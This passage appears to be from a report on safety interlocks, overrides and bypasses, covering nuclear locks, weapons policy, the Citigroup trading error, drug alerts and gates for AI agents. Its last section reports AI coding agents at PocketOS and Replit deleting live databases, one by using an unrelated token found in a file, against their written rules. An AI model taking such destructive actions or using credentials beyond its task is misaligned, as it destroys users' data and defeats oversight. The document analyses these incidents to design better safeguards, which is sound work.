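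The rule can also help an operator choose which actions to review. Suppose 10,000 actions contain one error on average, and a gate can identify the 500 riskiest, which carry 80% of the risk. Having the reviewer who catches half of all errors check those 500 costs 10,000 and saves 400,000 on average. Checking the other 9,500 costs 190,000 and saves only 100,000 on average, because each has about a 1 in 47,500 chance of error.

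Few operators can show that an action is safe enough to skip the review. To be 95% confident that the chance of error is below 1 in 50,000, an operator would need about 150,000 consecutive representative actions without an error.

Much also depends on r, which designers tend to assume rather than measure. Hossain and colleagues tune their monitor with a similar formula. It gives a penalty of 1 for blocking a plan and 0.3 for asking a person to confirm it, with further penalties for allowing an unsafe plan or interfering with a safe one. It counts an unsafe plan as missed only if the monitor allows it outright, so an unsafe plan sent to a person counts as caught, which amounts to assuming that r is 1. In their test on 128 synthetic plans, the monitor was good at detecting danger but chose the right response (allow, block, ask for confirmation or ask for a revision) only 64% of the time.

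The rule does not account for harm caused by delay. An operator can add the cost of delay to c. If waiting costs 80 on top of the 20, the threshold for the half-perfect reviewer rises to 1 in 5,000. The calculation is harder when both waiting and acting wrongly can kill. After a cardiac arrest, each minute without defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10% if nobody performs CPR, so waiting for a second signature could kill the patient.

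Comparing the cost of review with the average loss from errors assumes that money can make up for any loss. Averages make sense for a bank that makes millions of payments and can absorb the bad ones, but a firm with 500,000 in reserves won't survive a single loss of 1,000,000, however low the average is. The person who pays for the review is often not the one who suffers from the error. When an error causes a death, compensation goes to someone other than the victim.

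Another omission is the information that waiting can bring. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the prospect of such information gives reversible choices an extra value. Suppose an old building has an even chance of being historically important. Demolishing it gains 100 if it isn't and loses 80 if it is, so demolishing it today is worth 10 on average. If a year's research costs 5 and settles the question, waiting is worth 45 on average, because the owner then demolishes the building only if it isn't important. An action can therefore have a positive expected value and still be a mistake to take now.

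### Nuclear weapons: always and never

The possible loss from nuclear weapons is so large that the formula gives no useful answer. Their designers are required to make a weapon that always works when the proper authority orders its use and never works otherwise. These requirements conflict, because adding locks makes unauthorised use harder but also makes an authorised launch more likely to fail. If a launch needs two officers, each 98% likely to be present and to obey in time, it succeeds only about 96% of the time.

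An accident can complete the sequence of steps meant to prevent an unintended action. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The break-up took one of them through most of its arming steps in order, much as a deliberate drop would have. A safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such mechanisms, later concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Since 1968 US requirements have limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. To meet these limits, designers isolate the detonators behind "strong links", switches that close only on a signal pattern that stray current is very unlikely to produce. They also include "weak links", parts that the weapon needs to detonate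 and that fail in a fire before the strong links can give way.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to stop thieves, or people disobeying orders, from arming it. Without the code, the arming circuit stays open. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for US nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft. Later models also lock up after too many wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

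A code lock on a nuclear weapon cannot stop somebody who has the code, and people who care more about making sure the weapon will fire when ordered may weaken the lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that it would never delay a launch. The Air Force denied this in 2014. Britain's missile submarines carry no such lock, because an attack might destroy whoever was supposed to send the code.

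Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and two officers must turn launch keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule covers carrying out a launch order, but the US president alone decides whether to give one, so neither the rule nor the locks would stop a mistaken order that came through the proper channel.

### What US law and policy require

For conventional weapons, the main US text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers of such weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each strike. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst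 who explains that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official telling reporters that under the directive one "has always been in the loop".

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving the phrase about human judgment as ambiguous as it was in the 2012 edition. An interlock could not check compliance with that phrase. Another clause is much closer to a condition that a machine can apply. It requires a weapon to end an attack or get more input from its operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

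The directive is mostly a staged approval procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The directive bans no type of weapon, as Lawfare notes, and it does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. It also exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships by shooting down incoming missiles, where a delay could be fatal. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need, Basumallik and colleagues note. Under section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, the department must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days of issuing it, so Congress may learn of one only after the weapon is in use.

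Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Human control of those weapons depends on a written procedure rather than an interlock, so a new order could quickly end it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

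The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's interlock could conflict with that clause. Earlier that year Anthropic, an AI company, had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Congress has so far only stated a policy on AI and nuclear weapons. The provision in the defence authorisation act for 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The provision uses "should", forbids nothing and sets no penalty, although AGORA's summary presents it as a requirement. It covers the execution of a decision and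 leaves open how far AI may shape the advice that leads to one.

Guidance accompanying a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 set a firmer rule for executive branch agencies. It barred them from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum contains no equivalent ban and rescinds both Biden's memorandum, which the law firm Crowell & Moring identifies as National Security Memorandum-25, and its "associated guidance".

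*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it would write the Pentagon directive's review process into law and require a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and records of how the system chose its targets. The House committee's version was less detailed and deferred more to the Pentagon. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers were still publishing differing versions in early December, so the Senate committee's ban was not yet law.

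### Whether a human decision helps

One reason to require a human decision before an irreversible act is that a person may know something the system doesn't. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would hardly begin with so few. The software had no condition that accounted for this. Different people may also judge the same case differently, whereas every copy of a program makes the same mistake on the same input. And a person who decides can be held responsible for the decision afterwards.

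Human judgment can fail badly, as Ramos (2026) acknowledges in the title *We Shot the Wrong People*. Ramos, a veteran of a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, still argues for it.

The more damaging objection is that an approver in a hurry may exercise no judgment. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A person approved the shot, but that approval provided almost no protection. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that in September 2026 witnesses gave Congress a similar warning about AI-assisted targeting. Ray's guarantees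 extend to human approval only if the approver never lets a violation through.

In the formula, a rushed approver has a low r. An approver who catches 2% of errors is worth the cost of 20 only when more than one action in 1,000 is an error, and may do net harm if colleagues take less care because they expect a second check. The objection therefore applies more to nominal approval than to human decisions in general. An approver needs time, a source of information other than the system's recommendation, the authority to refuse, and few enough requests to give each one real attention.

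Operators can measure how reliably human reviewers catch errors before approving an action. Airport security services add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans during ordinary shifts and record how many the screeners catch. An operator could add known errors to an approval queue in the same way, provided that a later check stops any that reviewers miss.

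## Overrides, bypasses and ignored warnings

A soft block leaves the decision to the user who has just tried to act. Unlike a reviewer seeing the action for the first time, that user usually already believes it is right. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London overrode more than 600 warnings with one click, and a bank started to sell $189 billion of shares by mistake.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

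The trader worked for Citigroup's London-based broker, Citigroup Global Markets, and wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order screen had one box for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit cost about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

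The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority each describe what happened next in a *Final Notice* (2024). The trader checked the order in a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the system used −1 as the price, and the field displayed −58 million. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

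A window then opened with 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard blocks and the rest for soft ones. It showed 18 lines at a time, so the full list took up 40 screens. The trader didn't have to read the list before responding. One button cancelled the whole basket and another overrode every soft warning at once, and the trader clicked the second. The most useful warning was at the bottom of the list. The basket had triggered the desk's soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, but without the price feed the message gave no total and mentioned only a lack of market data.

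The hard blocks worked, but they applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. They removed 58 of the largest orders. A final confirmation box displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table shows how the bank's systems handled the basket.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
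| Hard blocks stop | 58 | $248 billion |
| Electronic trading system receives | 291 | $196 billion |
| That system refuses (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading algorithm starts to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
| Further controls suspend | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The regulators report slightly different figures because they count at different stages. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the $196 billion that reached the electronic trading system. The Financial Conduct Authority's press release, *FCA fines CGML £27,766,200 for failures in its trading systems and controls*, gives the $189 billion left after that system refused seven orders, so its blocked total is $255 billion instead of $248 billion. There were more hard-block warnings (65) than orders that the hard blocks stopped (58), presumably because some orders exceeded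 both limits. The last line of the table is lower than subtraction would give by $1.4 billion, the amount the bank had already sold.

That amount was small because the algorithm spread its sales over the whole day. At 9.07 the trader noticed a strange position on a risk screen, and at 9.10 cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. Meanwhile, an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. The mistake cost the firm $48 million, and none of the staff who monitored trades had caught it. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

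The regulators could point to a better control that Citigroup already used in New York. Since May 2013, the desk there had had a hard block on the total value of a basket, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. The London desk used the same order system without that block, which would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup would have struggled to argue that the control was unknown or impractical, and London added it, with the same limit, 11 days after the incident. The limit is still loose for this kind of trade. It would stop a $58 million order multiplied by more than 7,000, as happened here, but not one multiplied by 60.

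In August 2020 the bank's internal auditors had already reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. That November a trader on the same desk closed the same warning window and sent an order with the wrong price limits. The trader explained that data problems often made the window appear. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design may have trained traders to click through warnings, and the November incident supports this.

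The two fines totalled £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's enforcement action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the regulator. Both regulators accepted that the immediate cause was a typing error, but they fined the firm for failures in the controls that should have stopped it. Linklaters concludes that the regulators now expect hard blocks on the value of a basket, the value of each stock in it, the order's share of normal daily trading, and the price.

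### Why people defeat machine guards

The best-known figure on how often people defeat machine guards comes from a German study, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). It surveyed 940 people connected with metalworking firms, about two thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists. On average, they thought just under 37% of protective devices were out of action, permanently or at times. This figure is an average of opinions, although later accounts such as KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) present it as a measured rate. The firms' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

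The German accident insurers' umbrella body, DGUV, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines: 17.2% for particular tasks and 10% permanently. The estimate for wood and metalworking firms was 39.6%. These figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2006, because the older survey counted devices and the newer one counted machines, including any with only one of several guards out of action. Most respondents (57%) believed the practice had become less common over the previous ten years. DGUV recruited many of them through trade fairs, journals and social media, so they may have had a special interest in the subject, but even half their estimate would be about one machine in seven.

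The 2006 project also examined 202 cases of defeated guards, and inspectors asked the machines' users how this helped them. According to DGUV's copy of the results, about a quarter cited faster work, and many wanted a better view of the tool or the workpiece. Among machines with guards defeated for automatic running or for setting up, 30 to 40% had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. In the newer survey, respondents most often linked defeat to clearing faults (63%), setting up (52%) and repairs (51%). All of these tasks may require someone to watch the parts move, which is impossible if an interlock stops the machine when the guard opens.

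False blocks give people another reason to bypass an interlock. A door switch that trips whenever the machine vibrates delays work without protecting anyone. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), a guide for manufacturers and employers, adds that machines running outside their specification develop more faults, which gives people more reasons to reach inside.

Guards disabled for a special task also often stay disabled during normal running, as happened in 69% of such cases from 2006. Users seldom thought this dangerous. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Experience can mislead users. If a disabled guard injures its user once in 10,000 shifts, someone who works 220 shifts a year has an 80% chance of getting through ten years unhurt, and may reasonably feel that the guard was unnecessary. A firm with 100 such workers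 can expect about two injuries a year.

Managers often know that safeguards have been defeated. Half the respondents in the newer survey recalled a case in which a superior had been aware of it. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, against 22.9% elsewhere, and they were about twice as likely to report an accident (36.8% against 17.9%). The same people supplied both answers, so the link may partly reflect their perceptions. More than a fifth of respondents had also seen a manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard during installation or servicing. Enforcement alone has not solved the problem in Britain. *Machinery interlock standard changes* (Dyson, 2015) reports that the safety regulator had found the practice recurring in the same firms.

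ISO's 2024 standard on guard interlocks expects designers to address people's motives for defeating an interlock. It has a clause titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" and an annex on assessing that motivation. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* describes the previous edition's four-step process. The designer applies the basic requirements for choosing and mounting the device, then asks whether anyone would still gain by defeating it. If so, the designer tries to remove the reason, and makes defeat physically harder only if some motive remains.

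To find out why people might defeat a guard, DGUV recommends assessing every task on the machine, including rare ones, and involving a future user. If users need to see the tool move during set-up, the designer can remove that reason for defeating the guard by adding a mode in which the machine runs slowly with the guard open and stops when the user releases a button. If the designer only fitted a tamper-resistant switch, users could not do the job, and somebody would probably find a way round it eventually.

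Manufacturers also have a legal reason to follow the ISO standard. A June 2026 amendment to its European edition lists which requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive the edition covers, so the edition can support the same presumption as the control-system standard once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Manufacturers may also face civil claims after somebody removes a guard.

### Drug alerts and the habit of overriding

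Hospitals can measure overrides more exactly than factories can, because prescribing software records each one. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed existing studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2009 Thomas Isaac and colleagues examined more than 230,000 alerts from American outpatient practices and found that prescribers accepted about 9% of drug interaction alerts and 23% of allergy alerts.

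Many of these overrides were right. The patient may already take both drugs safely, or the recorded allergy may have been a stomach upset years ago. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that outpatient clinicians overrode about 53% of some 157,000 alerts, and that reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts. The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. A hospital has to examine the overridden cases to learn whether it has too many false blocks or too many careless users, and it may well have both.

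False blocks also make users careless, an effect clinicians call alert fatigue. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made a clinician about 30% less likely to accept a given one. If the effect compounds, five extra reminders cut acceptance to about a sixth of its original level. An accurate warning about a trivial drug interaction can therefore do harm, because the doctor pays less attention to the next warning. Citigroup's window was an extreme example of this problem, and approval prompts for AI agents can make users careless in the same way.

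A hospital can issue fewer warnings by switching off alerts that clinicians almost always override for good reasons, and it can move minor ones to a part of the screen where they don't interrupt. It can also require a specific reason for overriding the serious ones. But each alert it removes would occasionally have been useful, and the hospital then has to defend removing it. Software suppliers have the same incentive to keep warnings, since an injured patient may sue over a missing warning, while nobody sues over unnecessary ones.

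### The Vaught case

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, gave a patient the wrong drug after overriding a dispensing cabinet, a computerised drug cupboard. These cabinets normally release only the drugs on a patient's list, which a pharmacist has checked, but nurses can override this to take others when they can't wait.

The patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, was anxious about a scan, and her doctor had ordered the sedative Versed. Vaught typed "VE" into the cabinet and found nothing, because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override, typed the same two letters and took the first drug that came up, vecuronium. It paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing, and Murphey died the next day.

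After a search on two letters, the cabinet let Vaught withdraw a paralysing drug for a non-emergency patient without a second person's approval. She still had several chances to notice that it was the wrong drug. According to court documents, the cabinet displayed warnings, and the vial's cap read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". Vecuronium is also a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught then left Murphey without monitoring her breathing.

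Vaught admitted the mistake from the start. She told the state nursing board that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day, even to get bags of fluid, and that after a recent change of computer system, the hospital told nurses to use overrides to get around the resulting delays. By her account, Murphey's care alone had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. If so, overrides were routine, and a nurse who had used them many times that week, almost always to get the right drug, had little reason to slow down for another.

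In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Juries do not give reasons, but nurses at the hospital were allowed to use the override, and prosecutors relied on what she failed to notice or check afterwards. The conviction suggests that someone who overrides an interlock takes on the checks it would have performed, and that a jury may treat a gross failure to make them as criminal. It does not make overriding a cabinet a crime in itself.

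Prosecutors did not charge the hospital, which had settled with Murphey's family. Supporters of the prosecution could point out that an override is safe only if the person using it remains accountable, and that the vial carried a plain warning. Nursing organisations argued that fear of prison would make nurses hide errors, so hospitals would not learn of weaknesses in their equipment. This objection has force in this case, because punishing Vaught left the two-letter search in place for other nurses. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, recommended that cabinets require at least five letters, and the main manufacturers later added this feature.

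According to DGUV, a German court convicted a company's management of negligent homicide after a death at a glass-grinding machine. Somebody had removed the machine's light barrier, a beam that stops the machine when a person breaks it, and the court convicted management because it had tolerated the missing barrier. Maintenance and production staff received smaller penalties. The outcome gave managers a direct reason to look for bypasses that had become routine.

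### Managing a bypass

Some bypasses are necessary. A technician can't replace a sensor while the plant depends on it, and some start-up procedures pass through conditions that an interlock would normally prevent. The danger is that a bypass meant for one job becomes routine.

A vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008, killing two workers. The vessel broke down waste containing methomyl, a pesticide that releases heat as it decomposes. An interlock was supposed to keep the waste out until staff had filled the vessel with clean solvent and heated it to a minimum temperature, so that the methomyl would decompose as it arrived instead of building up. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2011 that staff had deliberately overridden this interlock while restarting the unit after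 long maintenance. The heater had had difficulty reaching the required temperature, and staff had come to bypass the interlock to get round the problem. This time methomyl built up in the vessel and then reacted out of control.

The Board also found pressure to resume production, incomplete equipment checks and poor training on a new control system. A stronger heater would have removed the motive for the bypass, as a proper setting mode does on a machine tool. Without a stronger heater, the plant needed a way to prevent the unit from starting until somebody had dealt with the missing protection.

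A properly managed bypass has five parts, and each guards against a different failure.

- **Authorisation** comes from somebody who understands the hazard and does not gain from a faster restart.
- **A time limit** ends the bypass unless somebody approves an extension.
- **Substitute protection** covers the same hazard in the meantime. For example, a worker with a radio might watch a tank's level and stand ready to close the valve.
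- **A record** tells the next shift what is out of service, and why.
- **Restoration** includes a test, because removing the bypass does not prove that the interlock works.

Citigroup broke several of these rules in software. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that, between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on one desk made about 985 changes to a safety limit without the approval the firm's policy required, and did not know they needed it. In March 2020 staff raised another threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices jump. They did not review it again until after the May 2022 incident, in which the original 5% threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. In January 2021 the firm switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a bug disabled other controls as well. Nobody noticed for four months, until the system generated more than a million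 orders for one stock at about 600 a second. Testing the remaining controls after the change might have exposed the bug.

Even a short bypass can make an interlock much less reliable. The single-channel interlock described earlier, with a yearly test, has an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.0044. If staff bypass it for 1% of the year, less than four days, the average rises to about 0.014 and the interlock drops from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1. The real effect may be worse, because people tend to bypass interlocks during start-ups and repairs, when plants are often at their most dangerous. An operator that claims a reliability figure for an interlock should therefore count the hours it spends out of service.

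When somebody discovers an unauthorised bypass, DGUV advises the employer to restore the protection immediately and then find out why it happened, without assigning blame. Visiting service technicians should record what they found and ask the employer to countersign the record. The signed record is also evidence that the employer knew about the bypass, which may be why some employers would prefer not to sign.

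### Whether there should be an override at all

Bypasses and bad overrides would matter less if designers used only hard blocks, which the United States once tried with seat belts. From the 1974 model year, federal rules led carmakers to fit most new cars with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. This partly worked. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed drivers on the road and found that those in the new cars wore belts about twice as often as those in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light.

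Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock. A bag of shopping or a dog on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and many owners had the interlock disconnected. In October 1974 Congress forbade the safety agency to require such interlocks, and that ban is still in force. Belt use rose after states began passing laws in 1984 that fined people for not wearing a seat belt, and it is now around 90%. People could break these laws, which also took years longer to have an effect, but the laws eventually achieved more than an interlock that drivers would not accept.

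Carmakers have since tried less restrictive versions. General Motors introduced a system for teenage drivers that keeps the car in park for up to 20 seconds if the driver's belt is undone, then lets it move. The delay is a nuisance for a driver who has forgotten the belt, but it won't strand someone who has to get away.

Emergencies are the best argument for an override, because the designer cannot list them all in advance. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a trial of an almost hard block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it cause serious bleeding. Half of the 1,981 clinicians had to contact the pharmacy to get past the block. In that group, 57% of the alerts led the doctor to drop the order, against 13.5% in the other group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who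 needed it immediately.

In the trial, a firm block changed behaviour about four times as often as the ordinary alert, and some of those changes probably prevented bleeding. But it was easy to identify particular patients harmed by delay, whereas nobody could tell which patients had avoided a bleed. Ethics committees and courts are therefore likely to notice the harm more readily than the benefit, whichever is larger.

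A broader objection concerns freedom. "Should We Make Crime Impossible?", a 2013 article by the law professor Michael Rich, discusses this objection to technology that a government could require to make an offence practically impossible. The obvious example is a car that won't drive when it detects alcohol. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require technology against impaired driving in new cars, but the agency missed its November 2024 deadline.

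There is a strong case for cars that block drunk driving. Drunk drivers kill thousands of Americans a year, punishment comes too late for the victims, and a drunk person is a poor judge of whether to drive. An override that the driver controls would defeat the purpose. But the law sometimes excuses people who break a rule to prevent something worse, such as a driver over the limit who is fleeing a wildfire. A court can consider that excuse afterwards, but a hard block would prevent the escape. Some philosophers would also object that people who cannot break a rule no longer choose to obey it. That seems a weak reason to tolerate deaths on the road, but it is a stronger objection to interlocks on speech or protest, where breaking a bad law has sometimes helped to change it.

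False blocks also matter. If Americans start their cars 500 million times a day, a detector that wrongly stops one sober driver in 10,000 would strand 50,000 people daily, including a few on their way to hospital.

An override can usually be restricted to certain people or situations. Individual traders could not override Citigroup's hard blocks, but the firm could still authorise someone else to approve a genuine $5 billion basket. Requiring a second person's approval works when that person is available and the action can wait a few minutes. A nurse whose patient has stopped breathing cannot wait, so hospitals need some drugs within immediate reach. They can keep paralysing drugs in sealed emergency kits, which a team treating that patient can open at once but a nurse fetching a sedative has no reason to touch.

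## Interlocks for AI agents that use software tools

A language model produces only text, so an AI agent needs other software to act. Kamath and colleagues define an agent as three parts: a model, a program called the runtime, and a tool runner. To act, the model writes a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to run it with, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. The runtime finds the call in the model's text and passes it to the tool runner, which executes it. The runtime then adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next call. Because the model cannot delete a file or move money unless the other two parts carry out its call, an interlock can stop the action at several points.

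### Where a gate can sit

A rule in the prompt takes almost no effort to add, but it is only a written procedure. A gate in the runtime checks each call before it reaches the tool runner, and it can take account of the whole conversation, including the user's request. However, it covers only calls that go through that runtime. Many agents have a general-purpose tool, such as a command line, that can do almost anything in a single call. The gate must determine what a command would do before applying a rule to it.

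An operator can also restrict the agent's credentials, the passwords or tokens that identify it to outside services, as with the database account that lacks permission to delete. However, such a restriction applies whether or not the user wants the deletion. The service that receives the call can have its own gate, which might require confirmation, delay a deletion or cap a payment. That gate covers every caller, including staff and automated scripts, but the service normally has no record of what the user told the agent.

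Gates further from the model share fewer of its faults but have less information about what the user wanted, which is a good reason to use more than one gate.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database (the AI Incident Database gives the date as 24 April). *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

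Crane, the founder, recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a credential failed to match. It then found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the database's host, a command to delete a storage volume. The volume held both the live data and its backups, so the command deleted both. The most recent other copy that Crane could find was three months old.

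One of the agent's written rules, which it later quoted, banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Anyone reading the rule would understand that it also ruled out wiping a database, but a gate that applied it word for word would have allowed the deletion. The rule was in the agent's prompt, which had no means of enforcing it, and Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing".

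When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This explanation, which many headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent sent the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation.

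According to Crane, Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. Nothing stopped the command that deleted the company's database, and it is not clear why. A few days later, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. He wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing warned him of this. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower tokens, including some that work only in one project and environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A token restricted to staging would have blocked the deletion. But of the narrower types, only the one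 for third-party apps seems to restrict which operations a caller may perform. A token for managing the live system's web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete the live database, so Crane's complaint is fairly well founded.

Railway did have a suitable interlock, but only on its website, where customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion. The same command sent by a program, such as a script or an AI agent, took effect immediately. Railway knew about the difference, because an employee had explained it in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. The employee also quoted a warning from the company's documentation. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

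Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and three days after the deletion it told Crane that it had recovered the data. For most of that time nobody could tell him whether the loss was permanent. Customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent a day helping those firms rebuild the records from payments and emails.

A similar case preceded PocketOS. In July 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) reported that an agent made by Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. A freeze that exists only as an instruction leaves the agent's access unchanged. In response, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones, which protects live data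 by limiting the agent's access instead of relying on its prompt.

### A rule-based gate, step by step

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing runtime gates. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son, who receives money regularly. The user might later have a colleague who is also called Bob. The rule's trigger is a transfer, its condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and its response is to ask the user.

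When the model proposes the transfer, AgentSpec intercepts the call before it reaches the tool runner. The trigger matches, so AgentSpec evaluates the condition with a short program that checks the recipient. If the recipient is a family member, the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead. Otherwise the agent pauses and makes the transfer only if the user agrees when asked.

Most of the difficulty lies in writing the short program. If it compares first names instead of account numbers, it will approve a payment to the wrong Bob. The trigger also has to match every tool that can move money. One of AgentSpec's other example conditions detects destructive commands such as "rm", which deletes files. The PocketOS agent used a general command for sending web requests, so a gate that checked only for familiar deletion commands would not have detected it.

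Asking the user is a soft block. AgentSpec can also stop the action, which is a hard block if the user cannot lift it, or carry out a different action that the designer chose in advance. It can instead prompt the language model to examine its own plan and decide what to do next. This is not an interlock, because the system being restrained makes the decision.

In tests, hand-written AgentSpec rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code, every hazardous action by simulated household robots and every traffic violation by simulated cars. The delays they added were measured in milliseconds. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules. About 96% of the robot actions that o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. For the cars, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

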